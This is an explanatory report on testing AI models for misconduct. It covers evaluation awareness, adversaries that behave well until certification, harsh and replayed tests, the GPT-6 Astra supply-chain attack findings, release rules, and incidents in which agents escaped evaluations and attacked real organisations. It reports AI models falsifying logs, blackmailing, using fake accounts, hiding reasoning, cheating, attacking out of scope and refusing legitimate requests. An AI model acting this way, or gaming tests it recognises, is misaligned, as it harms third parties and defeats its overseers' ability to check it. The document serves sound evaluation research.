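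Anthropic uses a measure closer to what the bounding argument needs. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the activity connects recognition of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports scores that high on 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticizes the system card for giving little or no estimate of whether recognizing the test made those choices better or worse, or by how much. In the terms used above, Anthropic has estimated something like *r* but not *g* or *h*.

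Models can come to recognise tests more often during training, even if nobody trains them to. OpenAI tracked o3 through a period of training that targeted only ability and included no conduct tests. Over that period, the share of conduct-test samples in which o3 mentioned an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%. Safety training can also increase recognition. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, reports that some alignment training at least doubled recognition.

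A fall in the measured rate of misconduct isn't necessarily good news. In the log-keeping scenario, o3 falsified entries in 95.2% of samples late in its ability training, and in 0.7% once released. The rate at which it wrote about oversight in its reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI says the model may have learned to act well for the intended reasons, or not to write such reasoning down, and that OpenAI is still working on ways to tell which. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports a similar admission in Anthropic's 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

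*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* (2026) lists three remedies, which are making tests resemble deployment, limiting what a model learns in training about how people test it, and suppressing its ability to recognise a test. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* tries the third. Its researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then added a fixed pattern to its internal activity during the test. The model then acted as it did in deployment. The researchers knew what deployment behaviour to expect because they had trained the model to produce it. With a commercial model, testers would have to argue that the added pattern removed recognition and did nothing else. If the pattern also made misconduct more likely, a pass would still be evidence of good conduct, but the pattern might have caused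 a failure.

### Good conduct that ends with the test

None of these measures can show that recognition is absent. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, works out how much harm could follow in the worst case. An evaluator watches a system do one task after another, counts harmful events, and issues a certificate once the record is good enough. An adversary can interfere with the system, for example by tampering with the information that its tools return, so the model itself need not be deceptive. The main theorem rests on four assumptions:

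1. While the adversary is inactive, everything the evaluator sees has exactly the same probabilities as it would for a system that nobody is attacking.
2. The adversary can tell when the evaluator has issued the certificate.
3. Nobody can withdraw the certificate, whatever happens afterwards.
4. The adversary still has access after certification, and can then cause a harmful event on each task with probability *v*.

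An adversary that does nothing until certification will get the system certified exactly as often, and as quickly, as if it weren't there. Suppose that certification permits *H* further tasks, that harmful events happen at a rate *p*<sub>clean</sub> without an adversary, and that a clean system earns its certificate with a probability of at least 1 − γ. The expected number of extra harmful events is then at least

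$$H\,(v-p_{\text{clean}})\,(1-\gamma)$$

With 10,000 tasks, a *v* of 50%, a clean rate of 1% and a 95% chance of certifying a clean system, the figure is 4,655 extra events.

The formula doesn't include the length of the test or the statistical rule behind the certificate. An evaluator who demands more evidence, but still certifies clean systems 95% of the time, faces the same 4,655 events. Changing the test alone can therefore lower the worst case only by denying certificates to more clean systems. If the first assumption holds, making the test harsher doesn't help either, because while the adversary is inactive, the system behaves under the harsher conditions exactly as a clean one would.

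Singh tested this on simulated banking tasks, using 48 assessments that all ended in certification. Each assessment then continued in two versions, one with the adversary active and one with it inactive. The assistant violated security on 96 of 192 tasks with the adversary active and on none of 191 with it inactive. The second assumption is less demanding than it sounds. In another experiment, a language model playing the adversary was not shown the certificate and got only unreliable hints about whether the assessment was still under way. On average, it estimated a 7% probability that certification had already happened during the assessment and 74% afterwards.

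An adversary of this kind would be a model that imitated a safe one perfectly in every test and could tell when testing was over. The theorem doesn't show that such a model exists. Fable 5.2 is far from imitating a safe model perfectly, since it still cheated in 7% of runs after the prompt identified the environment as a benchmark. The theorem is best read as a limit on what a test can prove without evidence from outside the test.

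The third assumption is the easiest for a developer to remove. The developer can watch the system after release and shut it down if harmful events become too common. Singh proves that a monitor that does this limits the harm even if the adversary knows its exact rule. In the example above, with the monitor set for an expected rate of 1% and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, the limit is about 431 events above the expected rate, down from 4,655. In a live trial, a monitor of this type cut violations from 12 to 3.8 in every 24 scheduled tasks, partly by stopping the assistant, which completed only about half the tasks. The monitor needs trustworthy records, and it doesn't help against a harm so serious that one event is too many.

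### The charge that such scenes are contrived

Besides passing a test too easily, a model may fail one too easily, according to Summerfield and his co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute. They compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. One researcher, Herb Terrace, recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

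Scenario writers may rule out a model's other ways of reaching its goal and put it under strong pressure. Summerfield and colleagues note, from the blackmail study's supplementary materials, that its scenario did both. The model's use of blackmail shows that it can behave this way, but reveals little about how often it would do so in a less contrived situation.

Critics question whether these tests measure scheming at all. Testers often tell a model to pursue a goal at all costs and then penalise it for doing so, which may instead test whether it follows instructions. The critics propose a harmless comparison, in which testers tell a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if it wavered between the two. A model that wavers between finishing its maths problems and obeying an order to shut down may be doing the same thing in a more frightening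 scenario. Few studies include a harmless comparison.

Researchers who build such tests often claim less than their critics think. A team that got a model to trade on inside information and then conceal it called the result an existence proof and drew no conclusion about how likely the behaviour was in practice. OpenAI defends stress tests as a way to cover situations that are very unlikely to arise in ordinary traffic and that a more natural test would miss, so the objection that a situation is improbable only repeats the reason for testing it.

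Some researchers have also added the missing comparisons. In one of OpenAI's tests, a high score leads to an unwelcome result, which gives the model a reason to underperform. In another version, a low score leads to that result instead, so the model has no such reason. During o3's training, its reasoning about being evaluated increased only in the first version, so exam-like questions alone can't explain the increase.

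Misconduct is harder to attribute to a test's cover story when nobody scripted it. Claude Opus 4.6 lied in the vending-machine simulation even though nobody had planted a scandal for it to find. Business Standard also mentions the 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models became focused on solving a cybersecurity evaluation and tried to obtain information about the evaluation itself.

The criticism is strongest against treating a 96% blackmail rate as a forecast. It does much less damage to the bounding argument, which doesn't depend on the scene being typical. If a model takes an unfair and extreme scene to be real and still behaves well, the unfairness makes the pass more impressive. Contrivance does weaken the evidence from a failure, because an obedient but otherwise harmless model may fail too, much as Shlegeris argued about failures found by a hard enough search. A pass is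 weaker evidence if the model recognizes the scene as a test. When a scene is both contrived and recognized, neither a pass nor a failure provides much evidence.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers with millions of users can test a new model on real conversations instead of invented scenes. Williams et al. take ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply. Automated graders count how often the replies contain each of 20 kinds of misconduct, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool, and the developer treats those rates as forecasts for the release. After the release, the developer grades real traffic in the same way and compares the results with the forecasts.

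OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the method's forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across several releases. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results. Where the rate of a kind of misconduct changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 92% of comparable cases, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before.

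Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model, largely because many of the rates hardly changed. The worst error concerned *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the software that produced the replayed replies and the software behind ChatGPT.

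Replayed conversations are considerably more realistic than staged scenes. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, so it could hardly tell them apart. This supports the fourth premise far better than a staged scene recognised as a test 99.99% of the time. It also makes Singh's second assumption harder to meet for a model that sees only the current conversation.

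Tool use is harder to replay than conversation. A coding assistant may issue hundreds of commands in one job, and letting an unreleased model run them on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead has another language model imitate the tools' responses. When this imitator had only a basic set-up, a model asked which of two recordings was real chose the imitation 11.6% of the time. When the imitator had the original files, a record of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

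Replayed conversations are no more tempting than real ones, so the acceleration factor is about 1, and a developer can lower the upper limit on the failure rate only by replaying more of them. If 300,000 independent replies contain no failure, the 95% upper limit is one in 100,000. For a service that sends 100 million replies a day, that allows up to 1,000 failures daily. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, whereas a staged scene could present the opportunity for it in every run.

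Testers can combine the two approaches. Anthropic now bases some of its scenarios on real internal transcripts, according to Business Standard. Testers could replay a conversation, strengthen one temptation in it step by step, and measure at each step how often the model classifies it as a test. They would have reason to stop when that rate starts to climb, because the test may be getting milder beyond that point. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting for it, as engineers do with dangerous traffic around automated vehicles. But old conversations can't contain opportunities that didn't exist when people wrote them, so if the new model can make payments and the old one couldn't, testers will still have to invent a scenario in which it might steal.

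## What to do when a system fails a harsher test

The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra a harsher test before OpenAI released it in September 2026, and the model failed. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes difficult hacking exercises that permitted attacks only on certain simulated networks. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. The testers checked whether Astra would leave the permitted networks and carry out a *supply-chain attack*, which here meant attacking the makers of public software that its target used. They switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block harmful hacking. Other language models simulated every tool, website and person, so no attack could reach anyone real.

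Astra carried out a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. A run counted if the model tried to deliver harmful code, even if the simulated maintainer then rejected it. Astra also invented identities and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The researchers found nothing in its instructions that encouraged this.

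### What the rate says about the released product

Souly and colleagues ran every test with Astra's classifiers off, in scenarios they wrote to be likely to make it attack strangers' software. The 29.2% therefore isn't an estimate of how often the released model does this. OpenAI sells Astra with the classifiers on, and the Institute thinks they would probably have blocked much of what it saw, but the report has no rate for the protected system. Nobody has measured the acceleration factor that would convert the result into a rate for ordinary customers.

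The figure may be too low even for the conditions of the test. Each run had a limit of 200 turns, and some ended while the model was still stuck on an early stage, such as setting up a false account.

It may also be too high, because Astra often reasoned about whether its surroundings were real and sometimes justified an attack by saying they were not. If it attacks only targets that it correctly takes to be simulated, the test overstates the danger. Souly and colleagues accept that this may have contributed. But within a single run Astra often described the same target as real at one point and simulated at another, and it sometimes attacked a target that it had called likely to be real. It also made mistakes about the evidence, in one case miscounting a 64-character string as 63 characters and concluding that the string was synthetic. A model that makes such mistakes could attack a real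 company that it believed was fake.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the opposite ranking, with Astra behaving better than Sol. OpenAI planted a second target that was off limits beside some of the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark, again without the usual safeguards. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, a monitor flagged serious misconduct 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra's more frequent reasoning about simulation may explain part of the reversal, though Souly and colleagues aren't confident that it does. A developer with only one of these tests would draw the wrong general conclusion about which model behaves better.

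The Institute's result shows that OpenAI can't count on Astra's restraint in this kind of situation. The safety of the release therefore depends more on the classifiers, isolating the model from outside systems, and the monitoring OpenAI applies whenever customers let Astra use tools.

### How to read a failure

A failure in a harsh test could come from the system, from one of the harsh conditions, or from a fault in the test. A developer can separate these possibilities in four steps:

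1. Reproduce the failure.
2. Restore the deployment conditions one at a time.
3. Record the step at which the failure disappears.
4. Ask whether that condition will reliably hold in use.

To reproduce a failure, testers rerun the scenario, then run variants of it, and a person reads the transcripts to catch grading errors and faults in the simulation. The Institute ran each scenario five times and checked its automated graders against human judgement. It also let the program running the simulation go back and correct a mistake that the model had detected. If a failure never recurs in 100 further runs, its rate is probably below 3%. Whether that is low enough depends on the harm, since a rate acceptable for rude replies could be far too high for attacks on hospitals.

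The Institute then restored one condition by stating clearly what was off limits. It added "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions and repeated ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often. Attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. The system card reports that in an earlier, less realistic version of the test, explicitly ruling out internet access cut attacks from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500. Most of the misconduct therefore depended on ambiguous instructions, but some of it did not. OpenAI could add a similar sentence to every customer's instructions, since it can't rely on customers to think of it themselves.

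Testers who change several conditions at once can't tell how much each one contributed to a failure. Most of Astra's runs began with a summary of earlier work, as if the model were partway through a long job. To check whether the summaries were responsible for the misbehavior, the researchers wrote scenarios without them, and Astra still misbehaved. But these scenarios also differed in other ways, so the researchers couldn't tell how much the summaries had contributed by comparing the two rates of misbehavior.

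The same steps work for dangerous capabilities. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes a later test in which the Institute asked models to take over Zero Energy, an invented company's simulated network. Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12, while Sol never succeeded.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists how the test was easier than a real attack. The models had no safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, one Windows protection was off, and a set-up error gave the models access to internal systems from the start. Each of these is a difference to remove in follow-up tests. AISI plans to address the access problem first, by testing models from both outside and inside the network.

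A restored condition may be reliable for some organizations but not others. A bank whose security staff work around the clock can expect someone to respond to an intruder. A small manufacturer without such staff would have to treat the original failure as relevant, even if the attack stopped working against an active security team. The test was also milder than a real attack in some respects, since a larger budget or human guidance might have improved the model's results. Restoring only the conditions that help the defender would therefore make the system look safer than it is.

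### An invented example

Suppose a company is about to release an assistant that maintains customers' servers. The company tests whether the assistant will use another team's password without permission. In the harsh test, there is no classifier, the instructions don't mention passwords, and the assistant can't finish the job without one. The numbers are invented, and each row of the table has 200 runs.

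| Conditions | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh test | 60 | 30% |
| Harsh test repeated with new scenarios | 54 | 27% |
| Job made possible, all else harsh | 46 | 23% |
| Password rules stated, all else harsh | 8 | 4% |
| Classifier on, all else harsh | 0 | at most 1.5% |
| All three conditions restored | 0 | at most 1.5% |

The failure is reproducible, and the impossible job explains little of it. Stating the rules removes most failures, but the company finds that only 30% of customers state them. Without the classifier, the average failure rate across customers in such jobs would be 0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 27%, or about 20%. If the company inserts the rules itself, the rate should be near 4% for everyone.

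The classifier removes every failure the company could observe, and ordinary customers can't turn it off. But the company also plans to let approved security researchers work without it, and for them the failure rate is still 27%, or 4% with the inserted rules. The company could reasonably release the ordinary version and hold back the researchers' version until it finds a better safeguard.

The company should run more trials first, because a failure rate of 1.5% would mean 150 failures in 10,000 such jobs. If it completed 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on failures would fall to about ten in 10,000. It should also keep the last row of the table, because safeguards that each look effective alone may interfere with one another when used together.

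### The release rule

No amount of diagnosis removes all the uncertainty, so the developer also has to decide how much risk to accept. Kaur derives a rule from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *L*, the *loss ratio*, be the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. If a needless delay costs 1 unit, releasing the system has an expected cost of *L* × P(unsafe), and holding it back has an expected cost of P(safe). Release is the cheaper choice when

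$$L\times P(\text{unsafe})\le P(\text{safe}) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{safe})}\le\frac{1}{L}$$

By Bayes' rule, the left side of the second inequality equals the odds before the test, *O*, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result, Λ. The rule is therefore to release the system only if

$$\Lambda\le\frac{1}{L\times O}$$

If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay and the developer starts from even odds that the model is safe, Λ must be 0.01 or less to justify release. Kaur calculates that meeting this standard would take 915 prompts without a failure if an unsafe model fails on one prompt in 100, and 92,097 if it fails on one in 10,000. Both figures assume that a safe model fails half as often.

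For the developer who initially put the chance that its system was unsafe at 20%, *O* is 1/4 and the required ratio is 0.04. One pass on the discriminating test gives a ratio of 1/9, or 0.11, which is too high. Two independent passes give 0.012, which meets the requirement.

The rule also shows when a failure should change the decision. Before any test, this developer should release the system only if *L* is 4 or less. A failure on the very harsh test, which most safe systems also fail, lowers that limit to 3.4, so it changes the decision only if *L* is between 3.4 and 4. After a failure on the discriminating test, the developer should release the system only if a needless delay would be more than twice as bad as an unsafe release.

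### When false alarms are worth accepting

Suppose developers have 100 systems, each with a 2% chance of being unsafe. Holding them all back would needlessly delay about 98 of them, while releasing them all would put about two unsafe systems into use. If the harm is catastrophic and *L* is 100, those two releases are as bad as 200 needless delays, so it is better to hold back all 100 systems. If the harm is minor and *L* is 2, they are only as bad as four needless delays, so holding everything back would be far worse than releasing everything.

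*L* also affects which test is worth running. Suppose the developer with the 20% estimate will release its system after a pass and hold it back after a failure. The table gives the expected loss, measured in needless delays, from following this policy with two of the earlier tests.

| Test | Safe systems it blocks | Unsafe systems it misses | Expected cost if *L* = 10 | Expected cost if *L* = 100 |
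|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminating | 10% | 10% | 0.28 | 2.08 |
| Very harsh | 85% | 0.1% | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The very harsh test is the better choice once *L* exceeds about 30, even though it blocks most safe systems. Below that, the harms it prevents aren't serious enough to justify the false alarms.

People will disagree about *L*. A company loses revenue during a delay, while people outside the company may suffer most of the harm from an unsafe release, so a company that counts only its own losses will choose a lower figure than the public would. Publishing the figure would at least let outsiders see the disagreement. The rule also covers only release and delay. A developer can often release a system to fewer people, or without its most dangerous tools, and should compare those options too.

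### Testing again after a fix

Fixing a failure and running the same test again may not show whether the underlying problem is gone. Suppose a red team finds 20 prompts that get past a model's refusals, and the developer trains the model to refuse those 20. The model will then probably pass the same test, whether it has learned to recognise the underlying danger or only the wording of the prompts.

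In terms of the likelihood ratio, the fix has made an unsafe system nearly as likely to pass as a safe one. The developer who failed the discriminating test was left with a 69% chance that the system was unsafe. If a patched system would pass the rerun 95% of the time when unsafe and 99% when safe, a pass lowers that chance only to 68%. A fresh campaign with the test's original failure rates would lower it to 20%. (Neither figure gives the fix itself any credit. A developer with independent reasons to think that it went deep could start below 69%.)

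Rerunning the failed test is still useful for checking that the fix worked on the known cases and that later changes haven't undone it. Software engineers call this a regression test. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra describes regression tests on jailbreaks found in earlier periods and new rounds of attack by the company's latest automated red-teamers.

A *held-out test* uses material that the developer has kept out of training. For Astra, OpenAI built a fixed set of jailbreak prompts and took half of them from an attack program that it had not used to generate training data. It also wrote two behavioral tests after training had finished. The first tested whether the model would try to get around a veto that a second model had just issued. Sol did so in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the second, the model met a barrier such as a refusal of access. Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of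 runs and Astra in 19%. These results are better evidence of improvement than a rerun would be, because Astra could not have been trained on tests written after its training ended.

Kaur recommends that developers report success rates for both known and new attacks. If known attacks succeed 1% of the time and new ones 30%, the fix works against the known attacks but hasn't removed the underlying weakness.

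Held-out tests become less reliable if a developer keeps using them. If a useless fix has a 20% chance of passing by luck, ten such fixes, tested independently, have an 89% chance of producing at least one pass. As with red-team campaigns, the developer should report every attempt, and save at least one test for the version it intends to release.

Fresh red teams help because they look in places that neither the developer nor the first team thought of. It makes sense to tell one team exactly what the developer changed, so that it can attack the fix, and to tell another nothing, so that the earlier findings don't narrow its search. If two teams attack the same version independently, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how many weaknesses remain unfound. Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses and the other finds 15, with five in common. The second team found a quarter of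 the first team's weaknesses, so it probably found about a quarter of all the weaknesses. That implies a total of about 60, of which the two teams have found 30. Teams that use similar methods will overlap more, which makes this estimate too low.

Astra's record shows the value of an outside test. OpenAI designed the forbidden-target test after an incident in July 2026. It says it penalised cheating in other tasks but built no training tasks to imitate the test or the incident, so Astra's score of zero was real evidence of better conduct. Yet the Institute, which wrote its own scenarios from similar incidents, found a closely related failure in more than a quarter of runs. The Institute warns that tests based on past incidents don't find kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown.

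### What harsh tests cost

Running a test is often less of a burden than acting on a failure. In the Zero Energy exercise, a typical successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Delaying a system after a failure withholds it from everyone who would have used it well, including people who would have used it to find and repair security flaws.

Stricter safeguards block more legitimate requests for as long as they remain in use. If a service handles ten million legitimate requests a day, raising its rate of wrongful refusals from 0.05% to 0.5% turns away 45,000 more of them daily. OpenAI tries to limit these refusals by making Astra more cautious only with users it flags as potentially high-risk. Most customers are unaffected, but a security researcher flagged by mistake will lose help with legitimate work. Better training can reduce both unsafe responses and wrongful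 refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and is less likely to refuse harmless ones.

Tests can also harm people not involved in them. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that autonomous agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal security evaluations. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during its own evaluations because a contractor's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet.

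AISI's *Incident Report* says that the Institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. It also says that on 28 July the Institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one exercise. OpenAI counts 19 such events, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the others involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which in the worst case attempted a supply-chain attack on real people. The instructions had named the permitted networks and several forbidden systems. A week earlier, UK AISI had reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

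Testers should weigh these harms when deciding whether to run a test. In the Institute's exercise, the conditions that made the test harsher also removed protections for other people. If testers switch off the classifiers, they need some other barrier between the model and the public, and it has to work even when the model misbehaves, because they are looking for misbehaviour.

### What the testers changed

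After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI imposed strict controls on training and evaluation. When it later judged that Astra might have reached its highest level of hacking ability, it also encrypted stored copies of the model and restricted access to them. It began monitoring all use of Astra models with tools, and an alarm now calls in people who can stop the work. New models of this kind must now pass conduct tests before staff can use them widely, and OpenAI paused any work that didn't yet comply.

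OpenAI also turned parts of the incident into new tests. In one, an agent with a browsing task finds a message board where other agents have supposedly left improper instructions. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none.

Anthropic published an investigation of its three incidents and then, in September, an assessment of how its models had behaved in them. Some of the models had described parts of their surroundings as simulated before attacking real targets. This is one reason the Institute doesn't dismiss Astra's attacks as harmless play in an obvious simulation.

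According to SecurityBrief UK, the Institute is tightening the rules for giving agents internet access and adding live monitoring that can stop forbidden actions. It is also reviewing its test designs so that containment doesn't depend on a model choosing to stay inside. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes a further test that uses 100 simulated scenarios to check whether models attack unrelated parties during security exercises. The Institute ran Zero Energy with the internet off.

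These changes make testing safer but can also make it less realistic. The Institute had allowed internet access in July partly so that its agents could download tools and work more like a human attacker. A closed network removes some of that help, which can make a test of ability milder than a real attack. A simulated internet restores the appearance of access, but a model may detect the simulation and behave differently. Souly and colleagues devoted much of their effort to this problem. They gave the simulator tools to produce accurate technical details and more chances to correct its errors, but Astra still found some errors.
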